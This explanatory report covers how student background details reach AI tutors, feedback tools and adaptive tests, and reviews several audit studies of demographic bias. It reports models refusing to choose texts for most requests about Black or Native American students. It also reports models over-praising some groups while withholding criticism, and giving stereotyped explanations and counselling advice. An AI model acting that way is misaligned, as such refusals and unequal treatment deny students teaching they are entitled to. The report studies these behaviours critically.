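# Student background information in AI tutoring and adaptive testing: privacy, consent and bias

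## What information about students reaches AI tutors and adaptive tests, and how?

AI tutors and feedback tools write explanations, hints or comments for an individual student. Adaptive tests choose each question based on the student's answers so far. Both can also take in background information, meaning facts about a student other than their work on the task, such as reading level, disability, race, first language or family income. Companies and researchers usually call the result personalisation.

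Suppose a teacher asks an AI tool for comments on an eighth-grader's essay. The student is learning English and comes from a low-income family, and the request includes both facts. The tool then works from something like the text below, which is loosely based on the instructions given to four AI models in *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford study of automated writing feedback. Line 4 is copied word for word from the study. Line 5 is invented, because the study's instructions had no line about income.

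| Line | Text | Who would usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You teach English in a middle school. | The company that makes the tool |
| 2 | Read the assignment and the essay, and comment on passages the student should revise. | The company |
| 3 | Copy out the passage that each comment refers to. | The company |
| 4 | The student has an English language learner designation. | The teacher, or school records |
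| 5 | The student comes from a low-income family. | The teacher, or school records |
| 6 | Assignment: a letter to the principal about compulsory community service. | The teacher |
| 7 | Essay: the student's full text. | The student |

Together these lines make up the prompt, which is all the text a large language model (LLM) receives before it replies. An LLM is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text. It writes its answer a small piece at a time, and everything in the prompt can influence each piece. Lines 4 and 5 arrive in the same form as the essay, with nothing to mark them as less important. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* (Sparks, 2026), an Education Week article, reports that a model treats all of the prompt as relevant, even a race or sex that has no bearing on the writing. That is probably too strong, since a model may give a line almost no weight. But a teacher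 can't tell from one set of comments which lines influenced them, and in many products never sees the full prompt.

An adaptive test can work without a language model. Its makers build a large store of questions and try them on many students to find out how hard each one is. A typical test starts with a question of medium difficulty. The program keeps a running estimate of the student's proficiency, called the ability estimate. It raises the estimate and picks a harder question after a right answer, and does the opposite after a wrong one. Changes to the estimate tend to get smaller as the student answers more questions, and the test stops after a set number of questions or once the estimate has settled.

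Background information can affect an adaptive test in two ways. It can change the testing conditions, as when a school orders large print or extra time. It can also change the starting point. A program might begin from the student's grade level or last year's score, and could in principle begin from the average for the student's demographic group.

### Three kinds of background information

Tan and colleagues sort the student details in their experiment into three kinds. Needs-based information concerns what a student needs in order to learn: attainment so far, a learning disability, or an English-learner designation. Identity-based information covers race, ethnicity and sex, and in other systems pronouns, language background and culture. The third kind is social or psychological information, such as motivation.

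These categories overlap. Tan and colleagues put the English-learner designation under needs and language background under identity, though for many children the two describe the same fact. Disability is also hard to classify. "Dyslexic" places a student in a group and leaves the reader to guess what follows from it, whereas a teacher or program can act directly on "needs large print".

Google's 2026 guide for teachers includes a sample prompt for having Gemini, Google's chatbot, rework an assignment for a student who needs reading support and has no internet access. The prompt specifies the help needed (three short summary sentences, definitions of the five hardest words and a fill-in-the-blank worksheet) without using a group label. But a home without internet hints at a low income. Such a hint is an implicit cue, as a name or a dialect can be, while line 5 in the table is an explicit cue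 because it states the attribute outright.

Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it context about specific students. Instead, she might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences for a short answer and that the goal is four or five. She would never use motivation to gauge writing proficiency, because it can change so much with the topic or task.

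### How the details get into the prompt

Teachers often type in information about their students. MagicSchool, a US company that sells AI tools to schools, offers a generator for individualized education programs (IEPs), the legally binding plans that US schools draw up for students in special education. According to Edutopia's *Using AI to Save Time and Reduce the Workload When Writing IEPs*, the teacher selects a grade level, adds a disability category such as autism, and writes a description of the student's behaviours, needs and strengths. MagicSchool also lists a tool that relates a lesson to a class's "interests and background", but does not define "background".

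A free-text box accepts almost any information about a student. In *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, Mian and Obinna (2025) tested the public demonstrations of MagicSchool's generator and a rival, Playground IEP. MagicSchool's generator refused some prompts containing sensitive words but accepted a student's sex. Playground IEP produced plans for two students the researchers described, a Jewish ten-year-old with ADHD and a Black sixteen-year-old with a chronic illness.

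Education Week (2025) found limited data on how teachers use AI for these plans, but reported that some use ChatGPT or Claude on their own instead of specialist products. It also described a bot that prompts teachers for a student's disability category, behaviours and strengths. One user built the bot based on guidance from New York's education department.

Teachers can also supply the details in advance. Edutopia explains that a teacher using MagicSchool can add instructions and classroom information to a student tool before sharing it. The chatbot then already has this information when the student opens it.

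School records are a second route, which doesn't require anyone to type in the information. The company Clever makes software that passes student records from districts to classroom apps. Its August 2022 field list includes sex, date of birth, race, Hispanic ethnicity and home language, along with English-learner, special-education and school-lunch status. The lunch field records whether a student gets free, reduced-price or full-price meals, which schools have long used as a rough measure of family income, so both student lines in the opening example could come from this list.

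Clever does require app makers to request access to the English-learner, lunch and special-education fields. Amplify, a curriculum company, warns districts that Clever may not share these three automatically and explains how staff can select them by hand. Clever's list doesn't mark race or home language this way, which is odd, since many parents would consider race at least as sensitive as lunch status. This shows only what an app can receive. Whether the app includes a given field in a prompt depends on how its maker built it.

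PowerSchool, which makes student-record software, described a much more direct link when it launched its assistant, PowerBuddy. In the company's undated announcement, *Transforming Education with Responsible AI*, Stumpf wrote that the assistant for students draws on grades, test scores, special-education plans, attendance, behaviour, social and emotional needs, and bus routes. The list ends with "and more", and much of the post is in the future tense, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted than of what PowerBuddy does in 2026.

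One current example is Google Classroom, where many teachers post assignments and keep grades. In June 2026, Google announced a connection between Classroom and Gemini for users over 18, which is on by default for education accounts (*Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals*, 2026). It lets Gemini use a class's assignments, grades and materials. A teacher can ask Gemini to form three project groups based on the last maths test or to list the students with the lowest scores. Gemini can fetch class information whenever it rates it as relevant, even if the teacher doesn't mention Classroom.

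Students also volunteer details. ChatGPT's study mode questions and guides learners instead of going straight to the answer. In its autumn 2026 help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, OpenAI suggests that learners state their level, the topic, their goal, what they already understand and any deadline, and that they upload notes or worksheets. It does not suggest stating race, sex, income or disability, but learners write in ordinary sentences, and a student who is stuck on a reading may well explain that English is their third language.

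A chatbot may have a memory that carries details a student mentions once into conversations months later. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI also warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user has shared it. ChatGPT's study mode can use this memory when memory is switched on. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, has a narrower version. Khan Academy's *New! Personalized AI Learning with Khanmigo Interests* describes an opt-in feature that picks out a student's interests from earlier chats and saves them for later sessions. The student can edit or delete them.

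The last route is the student's name, which may appear at the top of an uploaded essay or in the teacher's request. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use the name on the account when one of its memory settings is on. A name can suggest a student's sex and ethnicity without stating them, and this may affect the model's response.

### Where the documentation runs out

Parents cannot tell from any of this exactly what the model received about their child. Khan Academy's *How is my child's privacy and security protected* says that the organisation does not share names and personal information with the companies whose models it uses. That seems to rule out a good deal, but it is unclear whether "personal information" includes an English-learner label without a name attached, or a saved interest in, say, a particular church choir.

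It is also unclear whether students' names reach the model. AVID Open Access' *Khanmigo as an AI Personal Tutor and Assistant* tells teachers to type a student's name when they want a summary of that student's chats. Khan Academy may use the name to find the student and then remove it before calling the model, but its page for families does not describe such a step.

Contracts define the permitted uses of student data more precisely than the data fields those uses cover. Kearney R-I School District and Khan Academy's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025), a contract for a Missouri district that ran to mid-2026, bars Khan Academy from building a profile of a student for any purpose other than providing the service. The same clause permits the use of student data for "adaptive learning or customized student learning", without distinguishing test scores from demographic attributes.

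Tobin (2025), MagicSchool's technology chief, writes in *Your questions about MagicSchool AI data privacy, answered* that personally identifiable information never leaves the company's platform. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MagicSchool tells teachers to leave out names and addresses and promises to try to remove any that teachers include. Yet its *Terms of Service*, as of May 2025, let students enter their own names if the school has signed a data agreement. These rules mostly cover information that identifies a student. The IEP generator prompts teachers for a disability category, so a teacher can follow the advice on names and still send a detailed description of a child's difficulties. On its help page about data use, MagicSchool promises to protect identifiable information but does not list which student details go to outside AI providers.

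OpenAI is fairly open about where ChatGPT's memory comes from but much less open about what it contains. Users can read a summary of the memory, but OpenAI says that it may leave things out and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor behind the reply. In a school workspace, administrators can manage the memory settings, so the tutor may have quite different amounts of information about two students who use the same study mode.

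Lena Phalen, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Sparks that outside researchers also do not know what information about students these tools can access once a school has connected them to its other systems.

### The case for including the details

Designers start from a weakness of classroom teaching, which is that one teacher with thirty students has to pitch the lesson at a single level. Stumpf argues that "teaching to the middle" leaves many students out, even if it was the best option at that scale for a century. Software could explain material to each student at the right level, but it needs some information about the student to do so. Google reports that teachers find AI most helpful when it has the context of their classes.

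Some research supports the general idea. Tan and colleagues criticise how models personalise, but they accept that good feedback takes account of a student's needs, and they cite findings that learners prefer comments showing knowledge of their own work. Tobin argues from a commercial standpoint that refusing student data usually limits what a product can do without necessarily making it safer.

The argument is strongest for needs-based information. A tutor with a record of the skills a student has mastered can skip them, and a tool that has a student's reading level can simplify a text. OpenAI makes this case for study mode, saying it fits lessons to the learner's level by asking about skill and using memory of earlier chats. None of these companies gives a reason for telling a model a student's race or family income. MagicSchool's tool for "interests and background" comes closest, on the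 theory that students engage more with lessons that relate to their lives. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these details improves learning.

The hoped-for benefit comes with worries about privacy, consent and bias. A prompt can carry a child's disability or family circumstances to the maker of the app and on to the company that runs the model, and either might keep or lose this information. The child has often had no say. Google limits its Classroom connection to users over 18, but a teacher's request can draw on the grades of a class of thirteen-year-olds, in a system that was on by default and that an administrator left on. The details can also change the teaching in ways nobody asked for. Tan and colleagues got different feedback on identical essays when they changed only the line about the student.

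## How does an AI tutor's teaching change when it is told who the student is?

Researchers usually run a counterfactual audit to learn how a line such as "The student is Black" affects an AI tool's output. They give a model the same piece of student work with different descriptions of the student and compare the outputs. Because the work is identical, a consistent difference must come from the description. Real classrooms don't allow such a clean comparison because essays by English learners, for example, differ from other essays in ways that a teacher should respond to.

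One pair of outputs proves little, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can write two different comments on the same essay from the same prompt. An audit therefore needs hundreds of essays or problems. Researchers also have to choose, for example, whether to compare a prompt that describes a student as Black with one that describes the student as White or with one that has no description, and the two comparisons may give different results.

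An audit can show that a description of the student changed the teaching, but whether the change is bad is a separate judgement. Larger print for a student with poor eyesight, for example, is a welcome difference in treatment. No student received the teaching in the four audits below, so the audits can't show what anyone would have learned from it.

### Praise and correction in essay feedback

Tan and colleagues had four models each comment on the same 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, taken from a public collection. Half the essays were letters about community service, and half were arguments that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B from Meta. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". They then added one sentence about the student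 at a time.

The researchers compared word counts to find out what had changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "polished" makes up 30 of every 10,000 words in comments for students described as Black and 10 of every 10,000 for students described as White. The odds of meeting the word are then about three times as high in the first set. The natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1, is the word's log-odds ratio. A log-odds ratio of zero means the word is equally common in both sets. Rare words can give extreme ratios, so the method pulls each estimate towards the word's frequency in the two sets combined. Dividing the adjusted estimate by its standard error gives a z-score, which shows how far the difference stands out from chance.

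Tan and colleagues kept words that had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 and appeared at least 30 times. They removed words about the essay topics, looked for words that stood out in more than one model, and listed the top 20 "marked words" for each student description. The marked words for Black students include "great", "excellent", "powerful", "stereotype" and "systemic". Those for English learners include "spelling", "verb", "apostrophe" and "mistake", while "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" appeared less often.

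The next step was to measure what share of the feedback was marked words, leaving out very common words and words about the topic. Each row below uses its own list of 20 words.

| Description added to the prompt | Share of marked words with no description | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
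| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Does not meet academic standards | 10.6% | 2.4 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |

When the student was described as Black, the share of words from the "Black" list nearly tripled, from about 1% to about 3%. Describing the student as White also raised that share, by 0.35 percentage points, so part of the effect seems to come from mentioning any race.

These rises should be treated with some caution because Tan and colleagues chose the marked words for being more common in the labelled students' feedback, then counted them in that same feedback. Some rise was therefore almost certain. A cleaner method would be to pick the words using half of the essays and count them in the other half. With 600 essays and four models, the inflation is probably small compared with a near tripling, but this can't be checked from the published figures. The word lists for race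 and sex also depended heavily on the essay topic. Only 24–38% of their top words matched between the two topics, compared with 63–72% for learning needs and motivation, although Tan and colleagues found that many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms.

The models' comments illustrate the pattern. GPT-4o told a student described as Black, "Your personal story is powerful!" and suggested adding more about personal experience. Llama-3.3 told a student described as White, "Try to avoid vague statements like this," and asked for evidence from the article. Llama-3.1 wrote to a girl, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-3.5 advised another girl to explain how community service can "benefit girls like us". GPT-4o told an Asian student that capitalising "I" would "show self-respect and attention to detail".

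Tan and colleagues connect these comments to two habits that earlier research found in human teachers, especially White teachers of minority students: over-praising, and withholding criticism and substantive suggestions for fear of appearing racist. A student who hears that a vague paragraph is powerful has little reason to revise it, even if the feedback looks kind. In their reading, Black, Hispanic, Asian, female and unmotivated students, and those with learning disabilities, got more praise and less constructive criticism.

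When GPT-4o was told that a student was an English learner, its feedback narrowed to corrections such as "The correct spelling is 'technology'". Without the label, it was more likely to write, "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." Students described as below academic standards got short, blunt corrections. A label can therefore lead to too much criticism as well as too little, depending on the associated stereotype.

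There is a case for some of these changes, since a teacher might reasonably spend more time on grammar with an English learner. But the spelling mistakes were already visible in the essay, and labelling the student did not add any. Adjusting feedback by race is even harder to justify, because the label "Black" gives no information about which paragraph needs work. Nobody scored the comments for praise, criticism or usefulness, which weakens the evidence. The researchers inferred these qualities from word lists and picked example comments that contained the listed words.

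### Easier and harder explanations

The difficulty of the material may also change. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with 27 student characteristics, covering race and ethnicity, sex and gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. Only GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B did all the tasks.

In the choosing task, a model saw several ready-made explanations of one subject, in random order, and picked one for the student. The largest set of explanations came from a website that rewrites news stories at three levels for people learning English. In the writing task, the model wrote its own explanation. The researchers estimated the explanation's US school grade level by averaging the results of three readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length.

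They turned the results into two bias scores. For each category, such as income, they subtracted the category's average from each group's average and divided the result by the category's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out its groups are. The mean absolute bias is the average distance of the resulting values from zero. The maximum difference bias is the distance between the highest value and the lowest.

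Dividing by the spread between groups removes the size of the gaps from the scores. Suppose that low-, middle- and high-income students get explanations at grades 8, 10 and 12. The published formula gives a mean absolute bias of 0.82 and a maximum difference bias of 2.45. It gives the same scores if the grades are 9.9, 10 and 10.1, although no student would notice a difference of a fifth of a grade. A category with only two groups always has a mean absolute bias of 1 and a maximum difference bias of 2, however large the gap. If the researchers instead used the spread across individual explanations, larger gaps would give larger scores, but a reader still couldn't convert those scores back into school grades.

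This makes their ranking hard to interpret. Income had the highest mean absolute bias, income and disability had the highest maximum difference bias, and sex and race had the lowest scores on both measures. The scores appear in charts, and the text gives no grade-level gaps between groups. However, separate tests found that the differences in the choosing task were statistically significant for almost every category.

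Weissburg and colleagues also found that some biases were the reverse of the usual stereotype. When GPT-4o chose news articles, it gave female students easier texts than male students, but gave physically disabled and neurodivergent students harder texts than their peers. When it wrote its own explanations, disabled students got the simpler text and the sex difference no longer followed the stereotype. When choosing articles, Gemini and Llama reversed the stereotypes in every category. A reversed bias can still harm students by giving them explanations that are too hard.

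The choosing task may be a poor measure. As a check, the researchers included "beginner", "average" and "expert" students, and many models gave the expert easier texts than expected. If the task can't reliably separate an expert from a beginner, its results for demographic groups deserve less weight. The writing task did much better on the same kind of check. Models wrote at about grade 7 level for a child, grade 13 for a college student and grade 20 for an expert. In that task, the three main models all showed stereotypical gaps by disability, income and national origin.

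Some differences are visible without calculating a score. When asked to explain exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student a story about trading apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after God's resources. The models often answered a Hispanic student in Spanish, though the prompt was in English. In the choosing task, Llama refused to pick a text for more than 90% of requests about Black or Native American students, compared with less than 20% for every other group. The researchers removed these refusals before calculating the scores, so the scores leave out one of the clearest differences in treatment.

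The instructions may have encouraged all this, because they told the model to choose a level "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience with the topic" when the label was the only information about the student. A real tutor would usually have some of the student's work to judge from.

### Grade-level gaps for students in India

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) used much the same tasks in *Compounding Disadvantage* and did publish average grade levels. They invented 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles. Each Indian profile combined caste, income, disability, gender, location, type of college, school board and language of schooling (English versus Hindi or a regional language). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5-32B) explained competition maths problems and questions from India's engineering entrance exam. The table shows some of the gaps for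 Indian profiles.

| Comparison | Model and problems | Average grade levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income | Qwen 2.5-32B, entrance exam | 12.57 and 11.22 | 1.35 |
| High and low income | GPT-4o, competition maths | 9.15 and 8.46 | 0.69 |
| High and low income | GPT-4o-mini, entrance exam | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 |
| English and Hindi or regional schooling | Qwen 2.5-32B, entrance exam | 12.12 and 11.49 | 0.63 |
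| No disability and disability | GPT-4o-mini, entrance exam | 11.13 and 10.63 | 0.50 |
| No disability and disability | GPT-OSS 20B, competition maths | 7.61 and 7.89 | −0.28 |

Most of these gaps are less than one school grade. A student might not notice a half-grade difference in a single explanation, though it could matter over a year of lessons. The largest gap between income groups was among the American profiles, where Qwen wrote at grade 12.86 for high-income students and 11.28 for low-income ones.

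Caste had less effect than income. India's government sorts people into a General category and several groups that qualify for reserved college places, including the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes. The gap between General and Scheduled Caste students was close to zero in most tests. GPT-4o wrote slightly harder maths explanations for students from the Other Backward Classes than for General students (9.08 against 8.74), which reverses the usual hierarchy.

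Gupta and colleagues make stronger claims than their tables support. On the entrance exam, Qwen's income gap was twice its language gap, although they call language of instruction the largest effect in the study. Only Qwen and GPT-OSS show a statistically significant language gap. Qwen's two most complex maths explanations both went to students taught in Hindi or a regional language, yet the paper says all of the most complex ones went to students from English-medium schools. GPT-OSS shows a significant income gap only for Indian profiles on competition maths, which contradicts the claim that income mattered in every model, dataset and country.

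The paper's headline finding is a gap of 2.55 grades between the most and least privileged profiles, with disadvantages that compound rather than add up. That figure isn't in its tables, where the closest gap is 1.46 grades. It comes from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote at grade 11.33 for high-income students without a disability and 9.87 for low-income students with one. Low income alone lowered the level by 0.68 and disability alone by 0.63. These add up to 1.31, which accounts for most of the 1.46 gap.

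The design is also not a strict counterfactual audit, because the profiles differ in several ways at once. Of the 100 American profiles, 83 were rural and 66 attended an Ivy League university, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one detail. The significance tests assume that the 5,000 explanations are independent, but they come from 100 profiles and 50 problems, so small gaps may look more certain than they are.

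The readability formulas behind these grade levels can't detect physics mistakes or show which version of an explanation would teach a student more. In one example, Qwen's solution to a circuit problem scored at grade 18.7 when written for a high-income student at an elite college and at grade 8.4 when written for a disabled, low-income student at a state college. Basic definitions took up so much of the second version that it reached the length limit partway through the solution. Both versions find the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's voltage from the supply's, which is wrong for alternating current.

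### Tutoring over a whole conversation

Good tutoring depends on decisions that readability formulas don't measure, such as when to give a hint or point out a mistake. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested five models as tutors in conversations of up to ten turns about maths, physics and chemistry: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-5-mini. Another copy of Llama-3.1-8B played the student, with instructions to struggle, make mistakes and ask for the answer.

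The tutor received one fact about the student, while the simulated student's instructions stayed the same. The fact was one of nine descriptions covering gender (female or male), immigration (native-born or immigrant), first language (English or another) and family income (low, middle or high). Another model, gpt-oss-120b, checked whether each of the tutor's turns addressed the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with something to do, and corrected gently. Three researchers labelled 180 turns by hand, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

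For each question, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the score in one conversation from the score in its pair. They ranked the differences by size, added up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones, and divided the difference between the two sums by their combined total. The result, r, is 0 if the two sums are equal and 1 or −1 if all the differences favour the same group. The researchers treat 0.10 as the smallest effect that matters in practice.

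Most of the headline results are averages of the absolute value of r, which would be above zero even for a perfectly fair tutor. If r were 0.05 on one measure and −0.05 on another by chance, the absolute values would average 0.05 instead of cancelling out. For 500 questions, the standard formula gives an average of about 0.04 by chance. For the 150 physics questions used with GPT-5-mini, it gives about 0.075, and ties between conversations raise that figure. An average of 0.10 is therefore weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks.

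The 95% intervals printed beside the signed effects do little to separate real effects from chance. Half the width of each interval is 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of the effect, capped at 0.28, whether the tutor covered 907 maths questions or 150 physics questions. Zhao and colleagues describe repeatedly resampling the data to get the intervals, but that method would not produce intervals that follow such a rule.

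Some effects are still too large to dismiss easily. The three largest averages were all in physics: 0.28 for first language with DeepSeek, 0.22 for immigration with DeepSeek and 0.21 for first language with GPT-5-mini. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration matter most. Across all tutors and subjects, however, the averages are 0.12 for language, 0.10 for both income and immigration, and 0.08 for gender. Language has the highest average, but immigration only ties with income, so the case for immigration rests on a few high values.

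The direction of the effects was inconsistent. When TutorRL knew the student's first language, it addressed one language group's mistakes more often than the other's in maths, but less often in physics and chemistry. In physics, DeepSeek gave one language group more step-by-step guidance but was less likely to address that group's mistakes. The tables don't show which group a positive sign favours, so it is hard to tell which group got better teaching overall.

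Training a model to teach did not remove the differences. TutorRL, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training that rewards good tutoring, had a slightly smaller average gap than the original (0.10, down from 0.11). The gaps shrank in how gently it corrected students in physics and chemistry, but grew in how often it addressed mistakes in maths and physics. The first-language gap grew in all three subjects, including from 0.07 to 0.14 in maths, while the income and immigration gaps shrank. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so other training methods could do better or worse.

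More capable tutors weren't reliably fairer either. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five, had the most even results. It exceeded 0.10 in only one of the twelve combinations of subject and fact about the student, while Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in seven.

A separate experiment assigned the simulated student a gender and told the tutor either that gender or the opposite one. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap was wider when the genders didn't match. For Qwen in maths it rose from 0.07 to 0.24, and for GPT-5-mini in physics from 0.17 to 0.29. Wrong information in a school record could have a similar effect.

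Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the tutor's information about gender is a major source of bias. That is plausible, but a wider gap with mismatched information could also mean that both models respond to gender, in opposite directions. For example, telling the tutor that the student is female might add two points of guidance, while telling the simulated student that she is female might take one point away because she asks different questions. The gap between female and male students would then be one point when the information matches and three points when it doesn't, because the two effects would no longer offset each other.

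### Where the four studies agree and conflict

All four studies found that a short description of a student can change how an AI tutor teaches, even when the task stays the same. Their findings are much less consistent about which descriptions matter.

| Description | Tan and colleagues | Weissburg and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Largest proportional change in wording for "Black" | Among the lowest scores | Few significant gaps, all in Qwen | Not stated outright |
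| Income | Not tested | Among the highest scores | Up to 1.6 grades | Average effect of 0.10 |
| Disability | More praise and simpler wording | Direction depends on the task | Usually simpler text, sometimes the reverse | Not tested |
| First language or language of schooling | More grammar, less about argument | Not tested | Significant in two of four models | Largest average effect, 0.12 |
| Gender | Smallest change in wording | Among the lowest scores | Simpler text for non-binary students in some tests | Smallest average effect, 0.08 |

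The findings on race probably conflict less than they seem to. A comment about "young Black leaders" can have the same reading level as a comment about evidence, so a study of word choice can detect a change that readability formulas miss. The same may be true of gender. The findings on disability are harder to reconcile, because the effect changed direction between tasks in one study and between models in another. A school couldn't safely assume that a result for one tool applies to another.

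The instructions given to the models may explain some of the remaining differences. Weissburg and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues asked for material suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge but supplied almost no evidence of either, so a model may guess them from income or disability. Zhao and colleagues gave no such instruction, and their tutors could respond to the student's answers, yet gaps remained. Removing direct labels may not be enough to prevent these gaps. Three of the studies either tried prompts that left out a direct label or changed only the student's name, or cited evidence that models can infer such details.

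A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the four studies tested GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which were among the strongest public models in December 2026. The newest commercial model they tested was GPT-5-mini, and their only Claude and Gemini models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. They also did not test finished products such as Khanmigo or MagicSchool. The makers of these products add their own instructions, which may strengthen or weaken these effects.

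## Do grades, placement advice and factual answers change as well?

Teachers also use language models to grade work, students ask them factual questions, and researchers have begun to test them as school counsellors. These outputs are easier to compare than a tutor's style, because a grade is a number and an answer to a science question is right or wrong. They can also do more direct harm, since a student can't ignore being placed in a remedial class the way they could ignore an overly cheerful comment.

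### Advice from a simulated school counsellor

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) told six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat v3.2, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5) to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience. Each model could answer each question only with a letter from A to D, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4. On a question about a student's future, for example, 1 meant the service industry and 4 meant a professional career.

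The researchers wrote 900 short case descriptions, covering ten situations (such as course placement, gifted identification and a discipline referral) at nine levels of detail. Each description came in 15 versions. The control version mentioned only "a student". The other 14 specified one of eight combinations of race and sex, one of four levels of income or class, "first-generation" status, or an immigrant family. With three questions per situation, this produced 40,500 answers per model and 243,000 in all. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the control version's average score from each group's.

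The least detailed descriptions gave the model little more than the label, as in "A low-income student is being evaluated for college recommendations." Vague descriptions added adjectives such as "hardworking" or "inconsistent". Concrete ones gave a grade point average (GPA), an attendance rate and a disciplinary record. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Situation | Student | Detail in the prompt | Difference from "a student" |
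|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | Low-income | Label only | −0.59 |
| Graduation planning | Affluent | Label only | +0.39 |
| College counselling | African American girl | Label only | +0.37 |
| College counselling | Asian girl | Label only | +0.36 |
| Gifted identification | Immigrant family | Label only | −0.34 |
| Gifted identification | African American boy | Vague and negative | +0.56 |
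| Graduation planning | Asian girl | Vague and negative | +0.62 |

In graduation planning, the gap between low-income and affluent students was 0.98, almost a full step on a four-point scale. The class gap in college counselling was nearly as wide. Low-income students go to university less often on average, and steering a student towards work for that reason helps keep their attendance low. The average might justify the model's answer as a prediction, but a counsellor is supposed to give advice.

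Most comparisons showed no detectable effect. Adamczyk and colleagues tested 756 combinations of group, situation and level of detail and found statistically significant effects in 111 (14.7%). Their correction for multiple tests aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results, so five or six of the 111 may be false. The combinations cover six of the ten situations, because in the other four the three questions didn't measure the same thing consistently enough to average.

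Some results were unexpected. Research has found that human teachers underestimate Black students, yet the models gave African American girls higher college ratings than "a student". When the description was vague and negative, nearly every group scored above the control, as if having any label made the models' ratings more lenient. Ratings by race were generally favourable, but Hispanic boys received lower ratings for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities.

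The models also differed. GPT-5.2 had a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest class gaps. DeepSeek Reasoner favoured every racial group, including White students, over the unlabelled student.

Two other studies of university choices found opposite effects of income. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that the model Mistral recommended universities with a 41% lower reputation score to users with a "low-class" profile than to "high-class" users. Part of this gap could be sensible, since the universities recommended to low-class users were also more accessible, but students who never hear about a famous university can't apply for its scholarships. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), models made simulated admissions decisions and tended to prefer poorer applicants. At highly selective colleges, Google's Gemma admitted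 27% of applicants from the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth in the same performance bracket. The results may differ because models reward applicants for overcoming hardship when deciding admissions, but predict where students are likely to end up when advising them. Nobody has tested that explanation.

### Why detailed records reduce the gaps

The counselling gaps were much smaller when the prompt contained more solid information. Across all groups, the average absolute difference from the control was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete records. For the income and class labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with an average student's records. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

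Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models fill in missing facts with group associations. Similarly, someone guessing a stranger's height will guess higher if the stranger is a man, but won't need to consider sex if they can measure the height. A model told only that a student is "affluent" may rely on whatever its training text associates with affluence, while a GPA of 2.8 gives it better evidence.

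That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the models answered with single letters and no reasons, and the researchers didn't examine what happened inside them. A longer description might also weaken a label's effect simply by surrounding it with other words. In college counselling, however, the advantage for Asian girls grew from 0.36 to 0.46 when the researchers added a few lines of background, but no records, to the prompt. That is evidence against this explanation, though from only one group in one situation.

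The idea that models merely fill gaps with stereotypes doesn't explain other results well. For example, a vague negative description raised the scores of nearly every group. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training against bias has overcorrected in some cases, but they leave the cause of this increase open.

Records didn't always shrink the gaps either. One question was whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. With vague praise in the prompt, the models' answers put more blame on immigrant students than on the control, by 0.25 points. With average records, they put less blame on them, by 0.30 points, so the gap reversed and grew slightly. This question appeared only in the four situations outside the main analysis, so the headline average of 0.07 probably excludes it. DeepSeek Reasoner was another exception, with an average difference of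 +0.29 even with an average student's records.

The four-point scale may also hide small effects. If a model gives a "3" to every student with a GPA of 2.8, the measured bias is zero, even if it came closer to giving some of them a "2". It might still write a warmer recommendation letter for one student than for another.

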